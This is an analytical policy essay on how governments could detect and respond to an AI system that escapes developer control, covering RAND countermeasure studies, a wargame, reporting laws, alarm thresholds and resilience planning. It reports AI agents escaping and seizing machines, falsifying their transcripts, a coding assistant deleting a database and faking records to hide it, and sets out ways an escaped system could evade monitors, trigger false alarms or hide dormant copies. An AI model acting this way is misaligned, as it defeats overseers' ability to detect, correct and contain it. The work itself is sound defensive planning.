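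If a system had already spread worldwide, a government might look for one action that could reach all of it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, so its pessimistic conclusions do not apply to them.

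The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer lists four assumptions that would all have to hold:

- The pulses would do enough damage to the electronics the AI system relies on. This is highly uncertain, because buildings shield the equipment inside them and only a real attack would settle the question.
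- The United States would have enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them.
- The attack would hurt the AI system more than it hurt people's ability to survive and keep fighting it.
- Other nuclear powers would not mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

Vermeer gives an illustration of the number of weapons. One explosion might cover about 100,000 square kilometres with a strong enough pulse. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

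15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

That would still leave nine-tenths of the land without a strong pulse. Planners who knew exactly which sites the system occupied would need far fewer weapons, but they could probably cut the power to those sites instead.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but the network has few central points of control, and many of the companies that carry its main traffic are outside the United States. Disabling its directory of website names would leave many connections working for about a day, because copies of the directory are stored elsewhere, and a capable AI system might not need names at all. This still looks easier than other ways of shutting down the network, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the directory's central servers have their headquarters in American territory. Disconnecting the physical network would involve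 more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only slow or confine the system, and people would still have to find and remove it without the internet.

The remaining option is to use specialised AI. One program, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread across computers and use up the processing power that the escaped system needs. Another would hunt for copies of the system and delete them. A hunter under tight human control might be too weak to win, but one with more freedom could become a second escaped system. The hunter would have an important advantage because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the escaped system would have to steal its computing power.

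Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat a system that has already spread worldwide, though specialised AI looks somewhat more promising than the alternatives. Vermeer also concludes that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, because acting alone at short notice is risky and likely to fail, and that the lack of good remedies makes prevention especially important.

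The paper is a preliminary analysis rather than a test, but its main point does not depend on precise estimates, because each option needs several doubtful assumptions to hold at once. Some response planning can still help, since the options look bad largely because Vermeer assumes that nobody has prepared. With agreements already in place, several countries could act locally at the same time, which would probably do less damage and have a better chance of working.

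### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Officials could still choose the wrong response if they did not know what they were facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the senior officials on the American National Security Council who advise the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

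In the opening turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the next turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

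In the opening turn, the response the players wanted depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces to deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If the attacker was an AI system, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and seek its cooperation at the same time, so acting on a wrong guess could rule out the right response.

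The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The name is not entirely accurate, since isolating a data centre cuts off its customers. But officials can do something useful by taking such steps before they know who is responsible.

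After learning the truth, many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. According to Smith and colleagues, players wanted a way to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan in place before such a crisis. Players in all four runs also wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI. In two runs, they considered what to tell the public and disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous.

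Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The exercise is useful evidence of what such people would ask for, but it could not show which response would have worked. The designers also built uncertainty about who the attacker was into the scenario, though real attackers can be hard to identify too. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents.

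### What developers have to report

Governments can activate a plan only if someone tells them about the escape. Apollo Research notes that loss of control now appears in a California law, a US Senate bill and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but decision-makers still lack a shared definition they can act on.

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Developers must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A similar New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

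The European code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that need special attention. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting fault, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

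These deadlines are useful only if an escape counts as a reportable incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that most definitions require harm to have happened already. Under the California law, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to harm. The one exception the paper found is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights.

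By that reading, a system could copy itself to another country without triggering most of these duties, as long as nobody had yet been hurt. The Code of Practice may apply earlier, because an escape could count as a serious cybersecurity breach even at an early stage. But even a prompt report might come too late, since OpenAI's agents took control of machines at Hugging Face within hours.

Gomez and colleagues propose that some events should trigger escalation immediately, even if no one can show harm. These events include the theft of model weights and the loss of developer control. They compare this with international health rules, which require a country to report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. They argue that the time to intervene may be short, the harm may be severe and irreversible, and the developer may be unable to see what happens outside its own systems.

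They also want investigators to assess related incidents together, as European rules already require for computer failures at financial firms. This could have helped at OpenAI, where staff handled several warnings separately before the July attack.

Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents, some real and some constructed. The criteria led to full escalation for five, a lower-level alert for two and no international response for three. The only loss-of-control incident led to an alert. The test revealed gaps in the definitions, but ten hand-picked cases cannot show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm. Planners need a rough estimate of that rate to decide what an alarm should trigger.

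### How likely a threat must be before acting

Suppose an alarm suggests that an AI system has escaped. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the loss if it is real and nobody acts, C the cost of acting, and e the share of the loss that acting would avert. Responders pay C even if the alarm is false. The expected losses are

without acting: p × L

with acting: C + p × (1 − e) × L.

Acting is better when its expected loss is smaller:

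C + p × (1 − e) × L < p × L.

Moving the terms that contain L to one side gives C < p × e × L, so responders should act if

p > C / (e × L).

If acting causes a loss of 1 unit, the threatened loss is 100 units and acting would avert half of it, then responders should act once the probability of the threat exceeds 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 2%. Waiting until the threat is more likely than not would mean using a threshold of 50%, which is 25 times as high.

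They also have to work out what an alarm says about p. Suppose that one suspicious event in 1,000 is a real escape, and that a detector catches 95% of real escapes but also goes off in 2% of harmless cases. Out of 100,000 suspicious events, 100 are real and the detector catches 95 of them. It also gives 1,998 false alarms among the 99,900 harmless events. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

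95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%.

Only 4.5% of the alarms are real, but that is above the 2% threshold, so responders should act on every alarm. Doing so causes 2,093 units of loss but prevents 4,750, because each of the 95 real escapes would otherwise cause an extra 50. A manager who looked only at the record of false alarms might mistakenly switch the detector off.

The result depends heavily on how common real escapes are. If only one suspicious event in 10,000 were real, about 0.5% of alarms would be correct, and responders should ignore them. With this detector, responding to an alarm breaks even when about one suspicious event in 2,300 is real. Nobody knows the real rate that precisely or can calculate it from the 2026 incident counts.

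Responders may also become less careful after hundreds of false alarms, which would lower e, the share of the loss they avert. A hostile system could exploit this by setting off alarms on purpose. The best remedy is to make responding to an alarm take so little effort and cause so little disruption that people don't mind repeating it.

### Starting with cheap, reversible steps

Suppose responders can first pause the suspicious run, then isolate the data centre, then disconnect the national network. The table uses invented figures and keeps the threatened loss at 100 units. Each threshold comes from comparing the extra loss a step causes with the extra loss it averts.

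| Step | Extra cost | Total share of loss averted | Take the step if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | 0.1 | 40% | 0.25% |
| Isolate the data centre | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Disconnect the national network | 15 | 80% | 50% |

An alarm that is right 4.5% of the time justifies pausing the run but not isolating the data centre. If isolation were the only step available, its threshold would be 2%, and the same alarm would justify it. Having a less disruptive step ready, such as pausing the run, therefore means that most false alarms don't disrupt the data centre's customers.

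A pause also gives investigators time to run more checks. Suppose a second check confirms 90% of real escapes and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms. About 30% of the alarms it confirms are real, so responders should isolate the data centre. If a third check is equally accurate and independent of the others, about 79% of the alarms that both checks confirm are real, which is enough to justify disconnecting the network.

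These figures hold only if the checks are independent. Investigators who read the same transcripts three times have made only one check, and in the July incident some agents had put false entries in their transcripts. Investigators would do better to compare the transcripts with records that the agents could not alter, such as a network company's traffic logs or a data centre's electricity use.

Waiting for a better estimate is also risky, because the response may become less effective in the meantime. If isolation would avert half of the loss today but only a tenth tomorrow, because the system may have copied itself elsewhere by then, the threshold for using isolation alone rises from 2% to 10%. A pause helps only if it stops the system from acting while people investigate.

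The formula also suggests which steps can be automatic, like Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers, and which should need authorisation. If a single alarm puts the probability above a step's threshold, as with pausing a run in this example, the step can be automatic. If the threshold is higher, somebody should investigate first. Planners might still automate a step when people could not investigate in time, but they would have to accept the consequences of false alarms.

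#### Drastic measures

The formula can seem to justify almost anything if L is large enough. Suppose shutting down the power supply would cause 1,000 units of harm, human extinction would cause 1,000,000, and the shutdown would avert half of the harm from extinction. The threshold is then 0.2%, so an alarm that is right 4.5% of the time appears to justify cutting the power.

This calculation mistakenly uses the probability of escape instead of the probability of extinction. After the alarm, there is a 4.5% chance that a system has escaped, but most escapes would not cause extinction. If one real escape in 1,000 would, the probability of extinction is 0.0045%, far below the threshold. The estimate of the shutdown's harm may also be too low, because people without power would find it harder to fight the system, as Vermeer points out about electromagnetic pulses.

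The decision is still hard after this correction, because nobody can measure what proportion of real escapes would end in extinction. If it is more than about one in 23, the formula would favour the shutdown after all. Gruetzemacher's demand for strong verification is reasonable as long as less drastic steps can contain the system while people check, but much harder to defend if they cannot.

#### Ending the response

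Officials also need to know when to turn equipment back on, because a hostile system may have left dormant copies of itself. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a "safe mode" first, so that engineers can look for these copies. In the most extreme case, people might have to replace the affected equipment.

Planners can decide when to reconnect a network by comparing the loss from keeping it disconnected with the loss a surviving copy of the AI could cause. Suppose each day of disconnection causes a loss of 1 unit, and a surviving copy would cause a loss of 100 if the network came back. If one more day of searching has a 10% chance of finding such a copy in time to prevent that loss, the extra day is worthwhile only if the probability that a copy survives is above 10%. A long search that finds nothing should lower that probability, unless the system is good at hiding. Planners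 should agree before a crisis on what counts as a thorough search, because during one they may be under pressure to reconnect the network.

### Warning indicators

Alarms about a single event may come too late to start preparations that take months. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a longer-range warning system in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They borrow a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. Analysts list the behaviour that would signal danger, then look for evidence of it.

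The list has seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that people did not intend;
- manipulating people;
- deceiving people;
- avoiding shutdown or correction;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- pursuing the wrong goal competently in situations that differ from training;
- gradually becoming less safe during use.

Evidence of the indicators sets a warning level from 0 to 5. At Level 1, researchers see the behaviour only in experiments. Isolated incidents in real use raise the level to 2, and consistent patterns across several uses raise it to 3. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have failed and harm is occurring on a large scale. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether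 people can still reverse the situation.

That is a sensible dividing line, but the listed criteria do not always match it. In one of the report's examples, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide this, and falsely said that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception and a basic form of self-preservation in this case. It also involved concealment and measurable harm, which are signs of Level 4, yet they describe it as isolated and quickly contained. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether it belongs at Level 2 or Level 4.

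The indicators also come without error rates. An indicator is informative only if it is much more common before a dangerous escape than at other times. Suppose 95% of dangerous systems and 50% of harmless ones deceive people. If one system in 1,000 is dangerous, seeing a system deceive people raises the probability that it is dangerous from 0.1% to only about 0.19%. This matters in practice because METR found that agents routinely deceived people on hard tasks. Unauthorised acquisition of computing power may be a better warning sign, if ordinary agents rarely do it.

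Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Future systems may become dangerous in ways nobody has thought to list. A system may also be in wide use already by the time the warning reaches Level 4, and events may then move too fast for people to respond. They take no position on the current level and leave detailed countermeasures to later publications. A system good at concealment could also keep the warning level low.

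For these reasons, the levels are better suited to deciding when to prepare than when to cut off a network. A rise from Level 2 to Level 3 could prompt a government to rehearse its plan, fill gaps in its legal powers and test emergency communications. These steps are useful even if the warning is wrong. To activate the response, officials need a specific event, such as confirmation that a copy is running outside its developer's control, and an estimate of how much harm and good the next step would do.

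## How to divide effort between containment and preparing for escape

A government with a good response plan still has to decide how to divide effort between that plan and containment. The three-plan example treated this as a choice between whole budgets, but planners usually decide where the next engineer or the next million pounds should go. To do that, they need to know how the defences work together.

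### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible. For AI escape, containment and alignment both belong to prevention.

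Extinction happens only if all three layers fail. Let c be the probability that prevention fails, g the probability that the response then fails, and e the probability that resilience fails after both. The probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e.

If the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, p is 5%. Halving any one of them halves p to 2.5%.

It follows that planners should compare proportional improvements. Suppose the next unit of effort could reduce c from 0.2 to 0.15 or g from 0.5 to 0.4. The second change looks bigger, but it is a cut of 20%, while the first is a cut of 25%. Improving prevention would lower p to 3.75%, and improving the response would lower it only to 4%. More generally, if f(x) is the probability that a layer fails after planners have put effort x into it, a little more effort reduces p by the fraction

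−f′(x) / f(x)

per unit, where f′(x) is the rate at which f changes with effort. The next unit should go to the layer where this fraction is largest.

Each layer usually gets harder to improve as planners work on it. A hospital's first plan for losing its internet connection will fix the obvious problems, but the tenth revision may fix very little. The table shows invented figures for two layers.

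| Unit of effort | Cut in the chance that prevention fails | Cut in the chance that the response fails |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 25% |
| Second | 30% | 15% |
| Third | 10% | 5% |

A planner with two units of effort should put both into prevention, which would leave 35% of the original risk. Splitting them between prevention and response would leave 37.5%. But a third unit should go to response, where it would cut the remaining risk by 25%, compared with 10% in prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also conclude that spreading effort across all the layers is usually best once the budget is fairly large. If returns never diminished, it would be best to put everything into the layer where each unit cuts risk by the largest proportion.

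They make an exception for a layer that is almost certain to fail. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, nobody can stop the damage from becoming global, so they would spend nothing on containing the damage and put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food.

The formula counts only extinction, so a disaster that kills a billion people counts as a success if everyone else survives. Suppose a catastrophe kills 1 million people, a billion more die if it becomes global, and another 7 billion die if resilience also fails. With the same three probabilities, halving c would halve the expected number of deaths, but halving e would reduce it by only 39%. Planners who care about every death therefore have a reason to favour the earlier layers.

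### When one AI can defeat every layer

A system that gets past one layer is probably better than average at getting past the next. The layers are therefore linked in the same way as the steps from escape to catastrophe, but the 5% calculation treats their failures as independent.

Suppose that in 10% of cases the AI is capable enough to defeat every layer. In the other 90%, prevention fails with a probability of 1/9, and the response and resilience each fail with a probability of 4/9. Averaged over all cases, the layers are exactly as reliable as before. Prevention, for example, fails in 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20% of cases. But the probability of extinction is now

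0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9) × (4/9) × (4/9) ≈ 12%.

That is more than twice the original figure. Half of the AI systems that get past prevention are now highly capable, so the response fails against about 72% of the systems it faces, rather than 50%. Resilience then fails in about 83% of the remaining cases. A team that rehearsed against typical AI systems would not notice the difference, because typical systems seldom escape.

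Correlation also changes which efforts reduce risk the most. Halving the chance that resilience fails in the ordinary cases would reduce the total risk by only about one percentage point, but halving the share of cases in which the AI can defeat every layer of defense, from 10% to 5%, would reduce the total to about 7%. A developer could lower that share by delaying its most capable systems, or by building at least one layer that does not depend on outwitting them.

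Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed at the same time. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and judged that very high or suddenly increasing capability would undermine four of them and might undermine a fifth. The techniques that are easiest to adopt shared nearly all their weaknesses. This supports the general worry that safeguards can fail together. However, the analysis was exploratory and theoretical and covered ways to build and train models, so it does not measure how often containment and emergency responses would both fail.

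*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a software experiment in which coding agents based on 23 models wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and many of the programs failed in the same situations. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If a developer uses one AI system to build a sandbox, another to monitor it and a third to hunt for escaped copies, all three may therefore have the same blind spots.

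A weak layer of protection can reduce risk more than a strong one if it fails for different reasons than the existing layers. Suppose a barrier fails 10% of the time. Adding a second barrier that also fails 10% of the time, but fails in 80% of the cases where the first does, would leave an 8% chance that both fail. Adding a manual switch that fails 40% of the time, regardless of whether the barrier fails, would leave a 4% chance.

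### The argument for putting prevention first

Some people would put nearly all the effort into prevention because nobody has a reliable way to defeat an AI system that has spread worldwide. Vermeer's study of global countermeasures supports them. If the response to an escape would fail 98% of the time and a large programme could reduce this only to 95%, the total risk would fall by about 3%. The same money might reduce the risk much more if developers spent it on containment.

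Resilience may not be much better against a hostile system. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that an agent trying to kill everyone, such as a hostile AI, can anticipate people's plans for surviving. An underground shelter might protect people from a pandemic, but a hostile AI could look for the shelter.

The case is much weaker for escapes that people catch early. Suppose responders find 60% of escaped systems while they are still at one site, where the response fails 40% of the time. The other 40% have already spread, and the response fails against 98% of those. Overall, the response fails 63% of the time. If better preparation halved the failures at single sites but didn't help against systems that had spread, the overall failure rate would fall to 51%, a 19% reduction. Since there is no remedy for worldwide spread, it makes sense to put little effort into fighting it and to prepare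 for the first few hours, when a response can still prevent it.

Prevention is also unlikely to be complete. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems with tightly linked parts, because small failures combine in ways nobody foresees and spread before anyone can react. AI agents act quickly, and companies are adding them to systems that are already complicated. In a survey Jackson cites, only one in five companies adopting AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. This is good evidence that accidents will continue, but most of the accidents Jackson considers are far smaller than a national catastrophe, so the chance that prevention fails catastrophically could still be low.

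### The argument for putting resilience first

Gruetzemacher argues that resilience deserves priority because it is politically easier to achieve. Slowing AI development is contentious and alignment is technically uncertain, but governments can start protecting power and food supplies now.

Resilience can also make a drastic response easier to authorise. In the earlier example of graduated responses, disconnecting a national network caused 15 units of loss and averted 30 if the threat was real, so officials needed to be at least 50% sure that it was. If stockpiled food, local payment systems and paper medical records reduced the loss from disconnection to 6 units, officials would need to be only 20% sure. They could act sooner, although they would also disconnect the network by mistake more often.

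Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start. Researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe and how the loss of infrastructure would disrupt the food trade. Medicines and energy also need attention, especially gas supplies in cold countries in winter.

The political argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts to assess 11 kinds of measure. The experts considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions the least promising, and favoured voluntary standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks. This suggests that strict preventive rules face serious obstacles. But the experts answered in early 2025, before the escapes of 2026, and the study concerned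 incentives for AI developers, so it did not test whether governments would find food reserves any easier to adopt. Gruetzemacher says that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe, which counts against the claim that resilience is easy to achieve.

#### Can society be made hard to take over?

Gruetzemacher's more ambitious proposal is to keep recovery possible by relying on limits that no intelligence can overcome. It builds on work by the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater. Besides manual controls at power stations, it could include robots whose hardware stops them working unless people regularly renew a cryptographic authorisation.

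Such safeguards are attractive because they would work wherever the AI came from. Containment at a company does nothing about a model that anyone can download, or about a criminal who removes a model's safeguards. A power station that nobody can take over through a network is protected from both, as well as from an AI that escapes from a company.

There are strong reasons to doubt that this could protect a whole society. Disconnecting a computer from every network is one of the best-known safeguards, but the Stuxnet malware still reached the offline computers that controlled Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Even if cryptography is mathematically secure, the person holding the key could be bribed or deceived. An AI system could also attack many targets, including cars, water supplies, chemical plants and weapons, and it might invent weapons that nobody had prepared for. Protecting all of these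 targets could take years, and AI capabilities may advance faster than the defenses.

Requiring several people to approve a dangerous action is one of the more promising ideas. If an AI system had a 10% chance of persuading each of three officials, it would have a 0.1% chance of persuading all three, provided their decisions were independent. A forged order from their shared superior might persuade all three at once, so each official should verify the order in a different way.

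These doubts are a reason not to rely on a hardened society as the main defence, but individual safeguards can still help. A manual switch at a power station is useful even if the country's water supply remains vulnerable. Gruetzemacher warns, however, that governments must design such safeguards to withstand an AI adversary, because defences that would stop human attackers may not stop an AI.

### Riding out the arrival of advanced AI

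*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, also recommends resilience, but for a different reason. It mainly addresses rivalry between countries over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. If a government believes that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting and overwhelming advantage, it has a reason to rush or even to attack a rival that seems to be ahead. Under the rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster and keep options open, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

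During the Cold War, a country whose nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack had less reason to launch them hastily in a crisis. By analogy, a country confident that it could cope with a rival's AGI might feel less pressure to release its own system before containment was ready.

Rideout could reduce the risk of escape, but only indirectly. Deterrence may not influence an escaped AI system, because unlike a rival government it has no cities to protect or diplomats to call. The strategy also does not slow AI development, so it does not give developers more time to improve their barriers. It is better to treat rideout as a way of reducing pressure on containment than as a plan for surviving an escape.

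Jackson argues that resilience makes economic sense even if no catastrophe occurs. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents and misuse, while another adopts AI more slowly, gains 80 and loses 10. The slower country is 10 units a year better off. Jackson's own comparison is also hypothetical, so it cannot show how large the advantage would be. But the argument gives finance ministers who doubt that AI will ever escape a reason to pay for resilience.

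### Measures that help even if containment holds

Some preparations are valuable whether or not an AI system ever escapes, and others have almost no use until one does.

| Measure | Value if containment holds | Value after an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing insecure software | Keeps out criminals and spies | Gives the system fewer machines to take over |
| Communications that work without the internet | Help in storms and power cuts | Let responders coordinate when they cannot trust email |
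| Reserves of food and medicine | Help in wars, epidemics and bad harvests | Make it safer to disconnect networks |
| Backup power for hospitals and water supplies | Helps in ordinary blackouts | Keeps people alive while engineers shut down infrastructure |
| Programs that hunt for escaped copies | Little, and they could be dangerous themselves | Might find and delete copies |
| Procedures for checking equipment for dormant copies | Little | Help officials decide when to reconnect it |
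| Agreements to shut down data centres in several countries at once | Little | Could stop a system that one country cannot reach |

Let k be the cost of a measure, b its benefit if no escape happens, S its extra benefit if one does, and q the probability of an escape. The measure is worthwhile if

b + q × S > k,

or, when b is smaller than k,

q > (k − b) / S.

If a communication system costs 5 units and would save 40 in an escape, the probability of escape, q, must be above 12.5% to justify buying it for that purpose alone. If the system also saves 4 units in ordinary emergencies, q only needs to be above 2.5%. If it saves 5 or more, it is worth buying even if escape is impossible. Planners who use expected value and planners who minimise regret can easily agree on such measures, because little is lost if no escape happens.

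The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, uses a similar test to choose policies for AI that automates AI research. Its August 2026 report favours measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks turn out to be small. One proposal would use AI to find and repair flaws in the freely available software that essential services depend on. Another would translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into a programming language that rules out whole classes of security flaws. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a version of the same work for a wider audience, also proposes larger stockpiles of medical supplies and factories that stay ready to make more.

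Secure software is particularly valuable because it helps with both containment and preparing for escape. Fixing the same vulnerability could keep an agent inside its sandbox and keep an escaped agent out of a hospital's computers. The IFP report estimates that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months, so software that is secure today may not be secure next year, and keeping it secure will need continuing investment.

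A measure that helps in both ordinary emergencies and an AI escape can still be too small for an escape. A three-day food reserve may be enough for a regional storm, when lorries can bring more from elsewhere, but it would not last through a month-long shutdown of networks across a continent. Planners should check that a measure is large enough for an escape before they count it as preparation for one.

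Planners should also consider who else would pay for each measure. Banks already have good reasons to secure their software, and hospitals need generators anyway, but nobody has an everyday reason to practise closing data centres in several countries at once. A government with a small budget for AI emergencies may therefore achieve more by funding a few cheap measures that nobody else would fund, while its energy and health departments pay for the rest.

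### What preparing for escape could cost

Preparing for escape can take people away from containment. This matters more for computer security engineers, who could otherwise be improving a sandbox, than for experts on food storage, who could not. Planners should therefore count specialists as well as money, and assign scarce security engineers to preparation only when they would reduce the risk by a larger proportion there than in containment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that layers of defence can also interfere with each other in ways that the simple formula leaves out. For example, an internet shutdown might stop copies of the AI from spreading but prevent engineers from searching for the copies that remain.

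#### Taking more risks because there is a backstop

Developers might also take more risks if they believed that society could survive an escape. The IFP report gives this worry some support by suggesting that resilience could raise the level of danger at which AI research must slow. A higher threshold may be a reasonable response to lower risk, but it would give up some of the safety that resilience provided.

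In the three-plan example, splitting the budget reduced the loss after a failure from 100 units to 60. If developers became careless and the probability of failure rose from 10% to about 17%, the expected loss would be the same as before. Preparation would still be worthwhile if the probability rose by less than that and the preparation cost little.

Evidence from road safety is mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, so that safety rules had not reduced road deaths overall. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt laws saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers became less careful. People sometimes take more risks when they have more protection, but this does not always cancel the benefit.

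Drivers are an imperfect comparison, because a seat belt protects the person who chooses how fast to drive, whereas food reserves and hospital generators mainly protect the public. A developer that cared only about its own profits would therefore have little reason to change its behaviour because of them. The greater danger is that a government would relax its rules because it trusted these preparations. It could guard against this by judging each developer's containment as if the preparations did not exist. American nuclear regulators required evacuation plans in addition to containment buildings.

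#### Emergency powers, readable plans and fatalism

A law that lets officials close data centres or disconnect a country could also help them silence opponents. Gruetzemacher says a recovery that concentrated power would be inadequate even if it restored the infrastructure, and the IFP report warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. Measures such as radios and food reserves avoid most of this danger because they need few new powers. If a new power is necessary, the law can limit it to named facilities, require a judge to review each use, and make it expire after a few days unless parliament renews it.

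Refusing to create any powers in advance would not guarantee restraint. The report argues that if serious dangers appear before anyone has prepared, frightened politicians may rush into badly designed measures, such as a complete ban on AI data centres. A parliament can set better limits when it has time to debate them.

A hostile AI system might also read the plan. Planners can choose measures that work even against an adversary that knows about them, and can leave some decisions, such as which sites to inspect first, until an escape happens. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. Paper copies would also remain available after a network shutdown.

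The last worry is that talk of preparing for escape could make escape seem inevitable and better containment seem pointless. Jackson does say that people should assume a future of inevitable AI accidents, but making accidents rarer is valuable even if nobody can eliminate them. If the chance of a serious escape is 5% a year, there is a 40% chance of at least one in ten years. If developers reduce the annual chance to 1%, the ten-year chance falls to just under 10%.

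### Changing the division as evidence arrives

Planners can change how they divide effort over time. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways and used it to plan water management in the Rhine delta. Planners start with actions that make sense now and work out under what conditions each would stop meeting its objective. They then map the actions that could follow and choose signposts to monitor so that they can switch in time. For example, engineers can work out how far the sea would have to rise to make a flood defence inadequate and how long a replacement would take to build, even though they may not know when the sea will reach that level.

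Governments could begin with secure software, backup communications, reserves and a small team for the first hours of an AI escape. Developers would keep most of their security engineers on containment. Governments and developers would then agree on what evidence should change this division of effort.

| Evidence | Change in effort |
|---|---|
| Outside testers find that a model can keep copies of itself running on machines nobody gave it | Move more engineers to finding and removing copies, and rehearse shutting down several sites |
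| A model that anyone can download reaches the same ability | Put most new effort into response and resilience, because developers can no longer contain it |
| Responders repeatedly fail to stop a system in exercises once it reaches a second site | Stop expanding that response, and strengthen containment or delay the most capable models |
| Barriers withstand determined, expert attacks through several generations of models | Stop adding measures that are useful only after an escape, but keep the others |

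Two of these changes move effort towards containment or away from preparation. If every surprise led to a larger emergency budget, the plan would not really be adaptive.

The timing of each trigger depends on how long the next step takes. The IFP report estimates that models with downloadable weights trail the most advanced ones by about eight months. If a developer's model could spread by itself today, a downloadable model might be able to do so in about eight months. The emergency shutdown law from the earlier example took 18 months to pass, so it would arrive about ten months too late even if parliament started work today. Governments can leave faster steps, such as hiring search teams, until the trigger occurs.

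The report recommends something similar for companies that automate AI research. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation would help set danger thresholds in advance. If one were crossed, the government and companies would consider moving researchers and computing power from the riskiest work to safety research, resilience and everyday uses of AI. According to the report, the main benefit of these guidelines is that the government and companies would plan together, and no one would have to commit to following them.

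That may be too weak for a trigger that costs a company money. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause development shows how a voluntary commitment can disappear as competition grows. A government could instead name an outside body to judge whether the evidence meets the threshold, and give it a deadline for publishing its decision. If parliament wrote the threshold into the law that funds the response team, ministers could change it only in public.
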